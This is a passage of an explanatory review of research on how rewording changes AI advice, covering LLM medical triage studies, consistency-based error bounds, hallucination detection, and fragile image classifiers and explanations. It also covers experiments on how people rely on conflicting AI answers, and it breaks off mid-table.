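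Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and the rewrites often made this worse. One patient had stomach pain after a somewhat spicy lunch. In the uncertain version, the lunch was "possibly spicy" and the patient "might have" both diarrhoea and constipation. The physicians saw no need for tests in either version. All five models agreed with the physicians on the original but recommended a test or other resource for the rewrite.

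Hedging could also have the opposite effect. A cancer patient reported a week of pain and difficulty swallowing and asked whether this was a side effect of treatment. The rewrite changed "difficulty" to "some difficulty" and asked whether this was "likely" a side effect. For both versions, the physicians wanted to see the patient and order tests or other resources. Four of the five models stopped recommending either a visit or resources after the rewrite.

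### Did the rewrites alter the cases?

New advice could be correct if a rewrite changes the medical facts, even slightly. For example, "some difficulty swallowing" may describe a milder problem than "difficulty swallowing".

The researchers repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority advice was the same for the original and the rewrite. They did this separately for each question and each kind of rewrite, which removed 9% to 27% of the cases. If a model changes its advice on the remaining cases, it is reacting to something that did not change the physicians' decision. The table shows accuracy on all the original cases, followed by the average change in accuracy across the four kinds of rewrite for cases with stable physician advice.

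| | Original cases | Self-care | Visit | Tests and referrals | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 90.5% | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.4 | +0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 91.7% | −2.2 | −6.0 | −2.6 | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.9% | −6.9 | −16.3 | −15.6 | −13.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.7% | −4.6 | −2.5 | −3.4 | −3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 78.1% | −0.7 | −22.5 | −19.5 | −14.2 |
| MedGemma-27B | 74.2% | −3.7 | −0.2 | +0.1 | −1.3 |

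(The paper's summary gives −12.5 for DeepSeek's advice on visits, but its detailed results average −22.5, which is also the figure that fits the overall −14.2.)

The objection explains only some of the models' losses. With a colourful tone, GPT-4o's average loss was about 5.4 points on the stable cases, roughly half its loss on the full set. Qwen's loss hardly shrank, from 15.9 points to 14.8. MedGemma was the steadiest model, but its stability means little because it was less accurate than always giving the most common answer.

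Comparing the physicians' +0.8 with the models' losses gives a biased measure of who is more sensitive, because the researchers kept only cases on which the physicians' majority advice had not changed. The physicians' figure was therefore bound to be close to zero. Suppose a rewrite changes the physicians' advice on 20 of 100 messages and a model's advice on 20, independently of each other. On the 80 messages where the physicians' advice stayed the same, the model's advice would still change on about 16. Only the model would appear sensitive, although both were equally so. The comparison on the full set, about 5 points for the physicians against 10 for GPT-4o, is fairer.

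The remaining cases may also not have been medically identical. Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge that an unchanged yes-or-no answer does not prove that they were. A rewrite might make a problem seem a little less urgent without making it mild enough for the patient to stay at home. The physicians' vote could also have changed from 3–0 to 2–1, and the case would still count as stable.

Another problem is that GPT-4o wrote all the altered versions, with no neutral rewrite for comparison. On the stable cases, DeepSeek's accuracy on visits fell by 21 to 24 points under every kind of rewrite, whether it changed gender or tone. Such similar losses suggest that DeepSeek may have reacted to something the rewrites shared, perhaps small changes in phrasing that GPT-4o introduced.

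MedGemma's advice on visits was 8.5 points less accurate for women than for men, probably because the women's cases were harder for it for some reason other than the stated gender. After the genders were swapped, so that the women's cases described men, its advice on those cases was still 5.5 points less accurate. If the stated gender had caused the gap, the swap should have reversed it.

### Less care or more?

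An earlier paper, *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025), seems to have found the opposite problem. It reported that irrelevant changes to patients' messages made models' advice worse in ways that reduced care. The researchers tested GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and a medical model called Palmyra-Med. They varied gender and tone, added typos, stray spaces and exclamation marks, and put text entirely in capitals or lower case.

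The study ran the unaltered messages several times to account for random variation. Compared with these runs, the altered messages changed the advice on self-care 7.3 percentage points more often on average, and 12.9 points more often when the tone was colourful. Switches to less care were also more common, by 4.55 points for self-care, 3.79 for visits and 0.99 for tests and referrals.

These last figures count only changes toward reduced care, which the researchers focused on because they thought it might do more harm than unnecessary care. They did not report an equivalent figure for increased care, but if both sets of figures are shares of all cases, subtraction gives it. Advice on tests changed 3.2 points more often in total, so switches to more testing would have risen by about 2.2 points, more than twice the rise in switches to less testing. *The Medium is the Message* warns against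 expecting the advice to move reliably in either direction.

The same paper tested diagnosis on 1,333 exam-style and dermatology cases. Average accuracy fell by about 7 points, whether the model read a written case or questioned a simulated patient. Another check, with the temperature set to zero, is hard to interpret because the text gives 24% as the share of recommendations that changed, but the accompanying results list the same figure for the unaltered messages.

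*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared similar models with 36 medical students on 800 texts. The students recommended self-care about 37 percentage points more often than the models, which hardly ever recommended it. The paper concludes that gender and style affected the models more than the students.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak, because it rests on a measure called mutual information. This measures how much the answer to the original message reveals about the answer to the rewrite:

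MI = sum over all answers a and b of P(a, b) × log[ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

Here, a is the answer to the original and b is the answer to the rewrite. A high value is supposed to indicate stable advice, but the score also depends on how often the answer is "yes". A model that always answers "no" to the self-care question never changes its advice, yet it scores log(1), or 0. A student who says "yes" to half the messages and never changes an answer scores log(2), or 0.69. The models nearly always said "no" to self-care, so they would have scored low however stable they were.

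Other results in *The MedPerturb Dataset* suggest that colourful language affected the students strongly. The students' majority agreed with the models' majority about self-care in 38% of cases for the original cancer messages and 94% for the colourful versions. Three of the four models almost never recommended self-care for these patients, so most of the change must have come from students who now thought that the patient needed more care. These rewrites were also stronger than the ones in the 2026 study, since the rewriting model was instructed to add exclamations such as "wow".

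The students' advice also changed more than the models' when an AI-written summary replaced the original case description. The students recommended self-care over 30% more often and tests and referrals about 20% less often, while the models' average advice barely changed. The summaries may have left out or played down important symptoms. If so, the students responded reasonably to having less information, but the change in advice could still harm the patient.

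The three papers therefore do not show that models moved from recommending too little care to recommending too much. *The Medium is the Message* counted only switches to less care, while *Sense and Sensitivity* counted both unnecessary and missed care and found examples of each. In the earlier study, the models wrote free-form replies and another model extracted the recommendations, while the later study asked directly for a "yes" or "no". The models and the rewriting instructions also differed, so the results cannot show how much each difference mattered.

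### Members of the public asking in their own words

Rewrites by a language model may not resemble what people type. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) studied real conversations in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*), a randomized trial with 1,298 people in the UK. Participants read descriptions of medical situations and had to say what might be wrong and choose what to do, on a scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used any source they liked.

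When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group on either measure.

People left out symptoms that mattered and did not always follow a correct suggestion, so irrelevant wording cannot explain most of this gap. In the MIT studies, by contrast, the gender and tone rewrites were supposed to keep every medical fact.

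One pair of conversations does resemble the MIT experiments. Two participants sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. One got advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other got the correct advice to seek emergency care.

The example is alarming, but a single pair of messages cannot show why the answers differed. Chatbots usually generate text partly at random, so the same message might have received both answers. Small differences in wording can also matter medically. A sudden headache is a classic warning sign of this kind of bleed, so adding the word "suddenly" to a message may justify different advice.

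Patients also repeat what other people have told them. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) reports that GPT-4o became less accurate when a prompt assertively stated someone else's opinion, and recommends hedged language. That advice is hard to follow because, in *Sense and Sensitivity*, hedging a description of symptoms also made GPT-4o less accurate.

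All the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-4o is from 2024. Newer models may handle such messages better, but that isn't a safe assumption, because GPT-5.4 still lost accuracy when general questions contained typos. A fair test of newer models would repeat the physician comparison and add a neutral rewrite.

### Treating similar people similarly

If two patients have the same symptoms and only the more anxious writer is told to see a doctor, the advice is unfair as well as unreliable. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, turned the principle that similar people should be treated similarly into a mathematical condition:

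D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here x and y are two people, and d(x, y) measures how much they differ in ways that matter for the decision. M(x) gives the probability of each possible outcome for person x, and D measures how far apart two such sets of probabilities are. This is the Lipschitz inequality with a constant of 1, applied to people instead of images.

Suppose the only outcomes are "see a doctor" and "stay at home", and D is the difference in the probability of "see a doctor". If two patients are 0.1 apart and the first has a 90% chance of being sent to a doctor, the second must have at least an 80% chance.

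The condition uses probabilities because a firm yes-or-no rule would violate it at the decision boundary, where almost identical patients get opposite advice. But few patients would want their treatment chosen at random. In medicine, it may make more sense to apply the condition to a model's estimate of how urgent a case is, and accept that the final decision will change abruptly at a threshold.

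The hard part is choosing the distance measure d. Dwork and colleagues recognised this and wanted the choice to be public and open to revision. For a sprained ankle, two patients who differ only in gender should usually be at distance 0, so the condition requires the same probability of each recommendation for both. For abdominal pain, gender can change which illnesses are likely, so the distance should be greater. Counting edits does not help, because "really" and "suddenly" each add one word, though "suddenly" is more likely to matter medically.

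The MIT researchers had to make the same choice in practice. They used a list of sex-specific terms as a rough way to decide when gender should not matter. They also restricted the analysis to stable cases, which let the physicians decide which pairs of messages were similar enough to warrant the same advice. This is more sensible than counting words, but three yes-or-no votes give only a crude estimate of the distance between two patients.

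A model that orders tests for everyone meets the condition for any choice of d, but its advice may still be poor. The models in *The MedPerturb Dataset* came close to ordering tests for everyone on the cancer messages, but in about a third of the original cases, most of the students disagreed with them about tests and referrals.

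## What a stable answer says about whether it is right

If a patient asks a chatbot the same question in two wordings and gets "see a doctor" for one and "stay at home" for the other, at least one answer is wrong. The patient can be sure of this without knowing any medicine. If both wordings get the same answer, that answer could still be wrong.

### From disagreement to error

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each worded two ways, and its two answers differ for 20 of them. At least one answer in each of those 20 pairs is wrong, so at least 20 of the 200 answers, or 10%, are wrong.

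To put this generally, let d be the share of questions with different answers, and let e₁ and e₂ be the error rates for the two wordings. Two right answers to the same question cannot differ, so every disagreement involves an error in at least one wording:

d ≤ e₁ + e₂

The average error rate is (e₁ + e₂)/2, so it is at least d/2. This holds whether the wording or random sampling caused the disagreement.

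The lower bound on average error assumes that both wordings in a pair have the same single right answer. A request for a dinner recipe has many good answers, so getting two different recipes doesn't show that either is wrong. Some rewordings also change the question. If a share c of the pairs have different right answers, those pairs can disagree without any error, and the bound falls to (d − c)/2, where d is the share of all pairs that disagree. With 20% disagreement and 5% of pairs having different right answers, the average error is at least 7.5%.

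Comparing more than two wordings at once can give a higher minimum error rate. If five wordings of a question get the answers A, A, A, B and C, at most three can be right, so at least 40% are wrong. Seven of the ten possible pairs disagree, so the minimum from pairs alone, d/2, is only 35%.

The same reasoning works for questions whose answers nobody knows yet. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) checks whether a model's answers satisfy relations that must hold between the right answers. For example, the world record for the 100 metres cannot get slower. If a model forecasts 9.50 seconds for 2035 and 9.55 for 2040, at least one forecast is wrong.

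### Wrong in every wording

Stability does not set a matching upper limit on error, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. For example, it might name Sydney as the capital of Australia however the question is worded.

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested image classifiers under six mild changes, such as a slight blur or a two-degree rotation. A ResNet-18 kept its original label 91.2% of the time on CIFAR-10 photographs and 91.3% of the time on scans of the retina. Its accuracy was 86.4% on the photographs but only 62.9% on the scans. (The rotation had no effect on the scans, which were very small images, but leaving it out lowers the 91.3% only to about 89.6%.)

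The d/2 bound is weak here. A scan's label changed 8.7% of the time, which implies an average error of at least 4.4%, but the actual error on unaltered scans was 37.1%. Part of the gap between accuracy and consistency arose because nearly half of the training scans were normal, while the test set had equal numbers of all four classes. Correcting for this mismatch closed about 40% of the gap.

Among larger language models, those that answer paraphrased questions more consistently tend to be more accurate. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.79, but it also reports weaker models that were highly consistent and often wrong. Nor can a user rely on a correlation across models to decide which of one model's stable answers to believe.

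### When the answer should change

Suppose someone asks a model whether to take ibuprofen for back pain, and it answers yes. The person then adds, "I take warfarin." Warfarin is a blood thinner, and combining it with ibuprofen raises the risk of serious bleeding, so the advice should change. If the model ignored the added sentence and answered yes again, its answer would be stable but wrong.

Researchers call this fault excessive invariance. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) define an invariance-based adversarial example as an altered input that a person would put in a different class but that gets the same output from the network. To make some, they built an ImageNet classifier that can also run backwards. It turns an image into a list with as many numbers as the image has pixel values. Of these, 1,000 are the class scores,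 and the rest don't affect the decision. They combined the scores from one image with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second image but had exactly the same 1,000 class probabilities as the first. A gradient search produced nearly the same effect in an ordinary ResNet-152.

Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training loss, which trains a network to find enough evidence to label the training images but does not train it to use the rest.

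Even a small change to an input can make a network's stable answer wrong. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels, and overly invariant networks still labelled it 3. They also tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% for changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. They altered 100 digits within that limit, trying to change what people saw, and asked 40 people to label altered and unaltered digits. The network kept the original label for 96% of the altered digits but agreed with the people on only 63%. It agreed with them on 12% of the 50 digits that one researcher had altered by hand.

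The certificate was mathematically correct, but its radius was so large that it covered pictures of other digits. Other robust networks had the same problem. An ordinary network gave the same label as people on 51% of the altered digits that people saw as a different number. A network designed for robustness did so on only 8%, although its measured robust accuracy at this distance was 60%.

A network can learn such a rule because it seldom fails on the training data. In MNIST, for instance, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8, even after changes of 0.4 per pixel, but a digit can have as many bright pixels as an 8 without being one.

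Certificates for photographs cover much smaller distances, so they are less likely to extend into another class, but the risk still matters as those distances grow. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple using a change of l2 length 19. Random noise of the same length was invisible. No single limit on l2 distance can therefore require a network to keep its answer when the noise is added and change it when the pineapple replaces the goldfinch.

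A stability test for the ibuprofen question should include both rewordings that should not change the advice and added facts that should.

### Repeated answers as a warning

A model can be wrong every time, but many of its errors are less consistent. If it has no reliable basis for an answer, it may give a different one on each try. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use this to detect what they call confabulations, which are arbitrary wrong answers. (Confusingly, *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses the same word for errors that recur in every wording.)

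Their method samples several answers to a question and groups those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. It then computes

semantic entropy = −sum over groups of p × log(p)

where p is the share of the answers in each group. If seven of ten answers name one city, two name another and one names a third, the entropy is 0.80. If all ten name the same city it is 0, and if all ten differ it is 2.30. High entropy is a warning that the answer may be wrong.

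Researchers usually judge such warnings by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect method scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, called an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning as the model's original wrong answer. On four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for detecting inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 for detecting self-consistent ones.

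Entropy does poorly on self-consistent errors almost by definition, because their entropy is zero and no right answer can have lower entropy. Other methods also did worse on these errors, which is more informative. For example, the model's own probability for its answer had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.86 for inconsistent errors but 0.46 to 0.63 for self-consistent ones.

*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that about 12% of Llama 3 8B's wrong answers on a reading test were identical in all ten samples. Tan and colleagues found that larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many or slightly more self-consistent ones.

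Suppose a small model gets 25 of 100 questions wrong, and 10 of those errors are self-consistent. A larger model makes the same 10 self-consistent errors but only 3 inconsistent ones. The larger model is more accurate, but repeated sampling misses 10 of its 13 errors (77%), compared with 10 of the small model's 25 (40%).

### Results on newer models

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tested four language models, including GPT-5.4, on seven sets of questions and documents. Depending on the set, all the sampled answers fell into one group for 39% to 99% of the questions the models got wrong. For GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.62.

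Some of this failure comes from the grouping. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers that a separate model rated as similar enough, which can merge answers that differ in one important name or number. Using the degree of similarity instead of groups raised GPT-5.4's AUROC from 0.49 to 0.75 on financial summaries and from 0.50 to 0.77 on handwritten cheques. The answers must therefore have differed in informative ways that the grouping discarded. On SQuAD, a reading test, AUROC rose only from 0.48 to 0.55.

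The researchers also tried TopK, a score based on the probabilities of individual tokens. Its AUROC for GPT-5.4 ranged from 0.56 to 0.81. But when all the sampled answers fell into one group, 21% to 56% of the wrong ones scored as more certain than a typical right one. The sets contained only 30 to 200 examples each, so small differences between methods mean little.

### Asking a second model

A second model may not share the errors that the first makes consistently. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. In another test, they trained a detector to recognise wrong answers from the internal activity of Qwen2.5-7B. Adding the activity of Llama 3.1 70B as it processed the same answers raised the detector's AUROC for self-consistent errors on science questions from 0.83 to 0.88.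 This method requires labelled examples and access to the models' internals, which users of commercial chatbots lack.

Two models that agree can still both be wrong. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) shows how to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Suppose two models each accept both "17 × 24 = 408" and "17 × 24 = 418". The claims contradict each other, so the models share at least one error, whatever the product is. The rate of such double acceptances is a minimum for the rate of shared errors. But if both models accept only 418, nobody who doesn't know the product can tell them apart from two models that accept only 408. The paper concludes that, without known answers, no higher minimum is possible and the only maximum is loose.

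### What stability adds to confidence

The probability an image classifier gives its top answer tends to be lower when that answer is wrong, so it can be used to flag possible errors without repeated tests. Kalita and Singh asked whether a stability check adds to this. In 16 tests of convolutional networks, their score for consistency under the six mild changes had an average AUROC of 0.82 for detecting errors, while the top probability alone had 0.88. The check also took 8 to 15 times as long.

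A label can change only if the scores move far enough to close the margin between the top two, and that margin can be read from the original output. Stability therefore adds information only if the scores move more for wrong predictions than for right ones that started with the same scores. On clean images, they hardly did. Among predictions with similar margins, the size of the movement detected errors with an AUROC of 0.515, barely better than chance.

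Stability was more useful when something had distorted the model's confidence. Kalita and Singh attacked images with changes of up to 2/255 and tried to distinguish the attacked images from clean ones. The consistency score had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for the top probability, which was often higher for the attacked images. Attackers who knew about the check could evade it, but far fewer of their attacks then succeeded. Consistency also helped to detect errors on noisy photographs, but not on photographs damaged in other ways.

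### Does confidence show how close the boundary is?

A high margin does not always mean the decision boundary is far away, as the comparison between ResNet-56 and a 1-Lipschitz network showed. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) calls a network margin-consistent if ranking inputs by margin gives the same order as ranking them by distance to the boundary. In such a network, the decisions with the lowest margins are the most fragile. Checking whether a network has this property requires comparing the two rankings on test inputs.

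Kalita and Singh offer a way to use the margin without knowing the distance. They take a sample of images, apply the six changes and record the largest movement in each image's scores, multiplied by √2. If this number is below 8 for 95% of the sample, after a small correction for sample size, their rule certifies any new image with a margin above 8. The chance that a new image passes and still gets a different label under one of the six changes is at most 5%. The sample needs no labels, and the bound held in all 84 runs. However, the rule covers only those six changes and images that resemble the sample.

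Language models can also state their confidence in words or numbers, but this is a rougher guide. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that models rarely stated low confidence. The largest shifts in stated confidence came on questions where an attack also changed the answer, which suggests some link with fragility, but attacks could also shift confidence without changing the answer. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that stated confidence depended more on how a model was asked for a confidence rating than on how it was asked for an answer.

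*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) tested whether models could be talked out of their answers over several rounds. Answers that the models initially rated lower on a 0-to-5 confidence scale were more likely to change. But in 12 of 18 combinations of model and question set, the models were easier to persuade when they had to rate their confidence.

A low rating is therefore a reason to check an answer. A high one means less, because models give high ratings to most answers.

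### Explanations that change when the answer does not

People who cannot judge a recommendation directly may look at the reasons for it. For images, these are often given as a feature-importance map, which highlights the pixels that most influenced the decision. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) point out in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* that users often assume an explanation for one input also applies to similar inputs.

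Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, showed that this assumption can fail even when the decision is stable. They took 512 ImageNet photographs that a network classified correctly and mapped the importance of each pixel with three methods. The simplest method measures how steeply the network's score changes with each pixel. They then randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8 steps out of 255. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels were still among the top 1,000. Two random sets of 1,000 pixels from a 224 by 224 image would share only about 2%, so the overlap was above chance, but the maps still changed a lot for pictures that looked the same.

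Deliberately chosen perturbations did more damage. One moved the highlighted area in a photograph of a lorry to a cloud, though the network still recognised the lorry. The researchers also tested a method that explains a decision by naming the training images that influenced it most. An imperceptible change to a picture of a sunflower made the network even more confident that it was a sunflower, but the most influential images were now of roses.

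Ghorbani and colleagues stress that the maps were correct both times. Each described the slopes at its own input, and the slopes had changed.

### Curvature

Suppose a network outputs the larger of two positive inputs, which it can compute as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). For the inputs (1.00, 0.99), the output is 1.00 and the gradient is (1, 0), so the map assigns all the importance to the first input. For (0.99, 1.00), the output is still 1.00, but the gradient is (0, 1), so all the importance goes to the second. This can happen even though the function's Lipschitz constant is only 1, because a small Lipschitz constant limits how fast the output changes but not how fast the gradient changes.

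In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019), Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues traced unstable explanations to curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes. They altered a photograph of a dog until its explanation map closely matched that of a cat, while the network's outputs stayed almost the same. In another case, the map displayed a message that it had been manipulated. The method worked on six kinds of explanation and four network designs.

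The researchers considered two inputs with the same output and scaled the gradient to length 1, so that only its direction mattered. They proved that

change in explanation ≤ largest curvature × distance

where the distance follows a path along which the output stays constant. At a ReLU's corner, the slope jumps from 0 to 1, so the curvature is infinite and the bound gives no protection.

Their remedy replaces ReLU with a rounded version called softplus:

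softplus(z) = (1/β) × log(1 + e^(βz))

For large β, this function is almost the same as ReLU, while a smaller β spreads the change in slope over a wider range. The largest curvature is provably at most β times a constant that depends on the weights. In the two-input example with β = 1, the maps become about (0.5025, 0.4975) and (0.4975, 0.5025), which are nearly identical.

Setting β close to 1 largely restored the original maps for manipulated images. Averaging the maps of 10 to 50 noisy copies of an image had a similar effect but took more computation. Either kind of smoothing made the maps much harder to manipulate, even for attackers who knew about it.

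The explanation uses softplus, but the decision comes from the ReLU network, so the smoothed map describes a slightly different function. In the example, the map gives the two inputs almost equal importance, although at (1.00, 0.99) a tiny change to the second input has no effect on the ReLU network's output. The map may be a more useful summary of the neighbourhood, but it describes that one decision less exactly.

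### How often explanations are stable

Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, measured the stability of explanations on eight datasets, including loan data and measurements of beans. They altered each record in about 100 realistic ways that did not change the network's prediction. For each altered version, they combined three explanation methods to rank the features by importance, then compared the ranking with the original one. They called an explanation non-robust if the average rank correlation was below 0.80, which is the correlation after swapping two adjacent features in a ranking of four.

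They also trained three networks of different sizes on each collection and checked whether the networks made the same prediction. The table shows six of the eight collections.

| Collection | Non-robust explanations | Networks disagree when the explanation is robust | Networks disagree when it is non-robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ocean | 15.3% | 14.8% | 19.7% |
| Beans | 18.2% | 4.7% | 4.4% |
| Loans (HELOC) | 28.0% | 17.8% | 43.6% |
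| Income (Adult) | 29.5% | 6.2% | 19.3% |
| White wine | 66.0% | 5.9% | 7.6% |
| Mushrooms | 98.8% | 0% | 0% |

When networks disagree about a record, at least one prediction is wrong, so an unstable explanation was a useful warning for the loan and income data, but it gave no warning for the beans. On the mushrooms, almost every explanation fell below the stability threshold even though all three networks were 100% accurate.

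## How people react to unstable advice, and what rules require

A changed answer can be a sign to people that advice may be wrong. This helps only if they see the change and then reject wrong advice more often than right advice. In several experiments, people who saw conflicting answers followed advice less often, whether it was right or wrong.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) treats trust as an attitude, a person's expectation that something will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is the action the person then takes, such as following a recommendation. A system is trustworthy for a task if it does the task well enough to deserve trust.

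How much people trust a system can differ from how much they rely on it. A pharmacist may trust a dosing program and still check every dose because the hospital requires it. A colleague on the night shift may distrust the same program but follow it anyway for lack of time. How much either of them trusts the program doesn't affect how often it is wrong. Lee and See write that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex to understand fully. Neural networks usually are.

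Lee and See define misuse as relying on automation inappropriately and disuse as rejecting what it can do. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) describes trust as calibrated when it matches the system's actual performance, so that neither misuse nor disuse occurs. For a single piece of advice, the aim is appropriate reliance, which means following the advice if it is right and rejecting it if it is wrong.

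Researchers count people's responses to right and wrong advice separately, because the accuracy of final decisions does not measure how well people distinguish the two. Suppose an AI is right in 75 of 100 cases. A person who follows 80% of the right advice and rejects 40% of the wrong advice makes 60 + 10 = 70 correct decisions. Someone who follows all the advice makes 75 correct decisions without judging any of it.

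### Why a single answer hides instability

A person who asks a question once sees only one answer. If that answer is "see a doctor", it can look exactly the same whether the model would give it for 60% of reasonable wordings or for all of them.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 19,000 examples of how people guess where else a model will succeed after seeing it get something right or wrong. The guesses were consistent enough for a program to predict, but they did not always match the models' strengths. When the stakes were high, more capable models could do worse on the questions people chose to give them. Instability probably adds to this mismatch. A doctor who can answer a hard question can usually still answer it when it contains a typo, so people have little reason to suspect that a model might not.

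### When an answer contradicts itself

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight factual questions with two possible answers each. A fictional AI called Theta answered every question and was right half the time. The questions were hard enough that most people in a pilot study got them wrong. Theta's answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

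Explanations made people agree with Theta more often whether it was right or wrong. Agreement rose from 67.2% to 78.2% for right answers and from 78.2% to 82.8% for wrong ones. Sources without an explanation worked better, raising agreement with right answers to 73.4% and lowering agreement with wrong ones to 68.2%.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Most people still agreed with a wrong answer when its explanation contained a contradiction, though less often than when it did not (69.7% compared with 83.3%).

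None of the right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have rejected right answers that did just as often. The contradictions also arose by chance in the AI-written text and affected only three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways.

Before this experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT freely on 48 tasks. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong on 13 of the tasks, and people ended up agreeing with it on nine of those. Some participants said they became more confident when ChatGPT repeated an answer and less confident when it changed one.

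### When several answers disagree

In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. After answering, participants read one, two or three ChatGPT passages. Some passages named the United Kingdom, which is correct, and others named Germany.

People rated the AI as less capable when its passages disagreed. Their understanding of what they had read improved when two passages disagreed, but not when three did. People were easily swayed when the passages agreed. Of the 19 who first answered correctly and then saw only wrong passages, 18 switched to the wrong answer.

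In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) studied panels of separate AI models. They gave 260 people short profiles and asked them to predict a person's income bracket, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. Each participant had one, three or five AI advisers, and each adviser was right 70% of the time.

The table shows how often people switched to the majority's answer when they had three answers to consider and their own first answer differed from the majority's. "United" means all three answers agreed, and "split" means two against one.

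| Task | Right advice, united | Right advice, split | Wrong advice, united | Wrong advice, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobel laureates (Lee and colleagues) | 92% | 71% | 89% | 69% |
| Income (Tsuchiya and Baba) | 90% | 46% | 79% | 40% |
| Reoffending (Tsuchiya and Baba) | 54% | 31% | 58% | 25% |
| Speed dating (Tsuchiya and Baba) | 59% | 37% | 68% | 35% |

People followed split advice less often in every task, even when the majority was right. On the Nobel question, switching to right advice and switching to wrong advice fell by almost the same amount, about 20 percentage points, but the groups were small (9 to 38 people). In the reoffending and dating tasks, people became somewhat more selective. Switching to wrong advice fell by 33 points in both tasks, while switching to right advice fell by 23 and 22 points.

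Such a drop helps only if the majority is wrong often enough. On reoffending, a split among the advisers prevented 23 correct switches per 100 cases with right advice and 33 harmful ones per 100 cases with wrong advice. It would therefore improve decisions only if the majority were wrong in more than 41% of the cases where the person disagreed with it (23/(23 + 33)). On income, the threshold is 53%. These figures are rough because the advisers agreed on some profiles and split on others, and people may also have found theLatter harder to judge.

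Tsuchiya and Baba found that even with five advisers, advice no longer improved accuracy significantly in any task when the advisers split three to two.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports similar caution in quiz teams that could consult two AIs. When the AIs disagreed, teams switched answers only 45% of the time, even if one of the AIs was right. If one AI backed a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the right answer in 64.5% of cases.

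People may handle a second opinion better when they ask for it. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) describes an experiment with 336 people in which those who requested second opinions followed wrong advice less often, without rejecting right advice more often. But this happened only where the second opinions mostly agreed with the AI, and people who ask may differ from those who don't.

*The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman, 2025) comes closest to testing how people react when one model is asked the same question repeatedly. Each of its 19 participants saw both a single GPT-4 answer and sets of ten answers to the same question. The study found no significant effect on trust, but with so few participants it could have missed a moderate one. Several participants used agreement among the ten answers as a check, and one took the differences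 as a sign that the model knew a lot.

### When agreement persuades

Agreement can mislead people when it is no guide to accuracy. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the prices of 16 used cars were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 had judged each price from the car's photographs, from its specifications and from both together. All participants received the combined judgement as advice, and half also received the two separate ones.

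The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate judgements agreed, which meant that agreement was no reason to trust the advice more.

| | Separate judgements hidden | Separate judgements shown |
|---|---|---|
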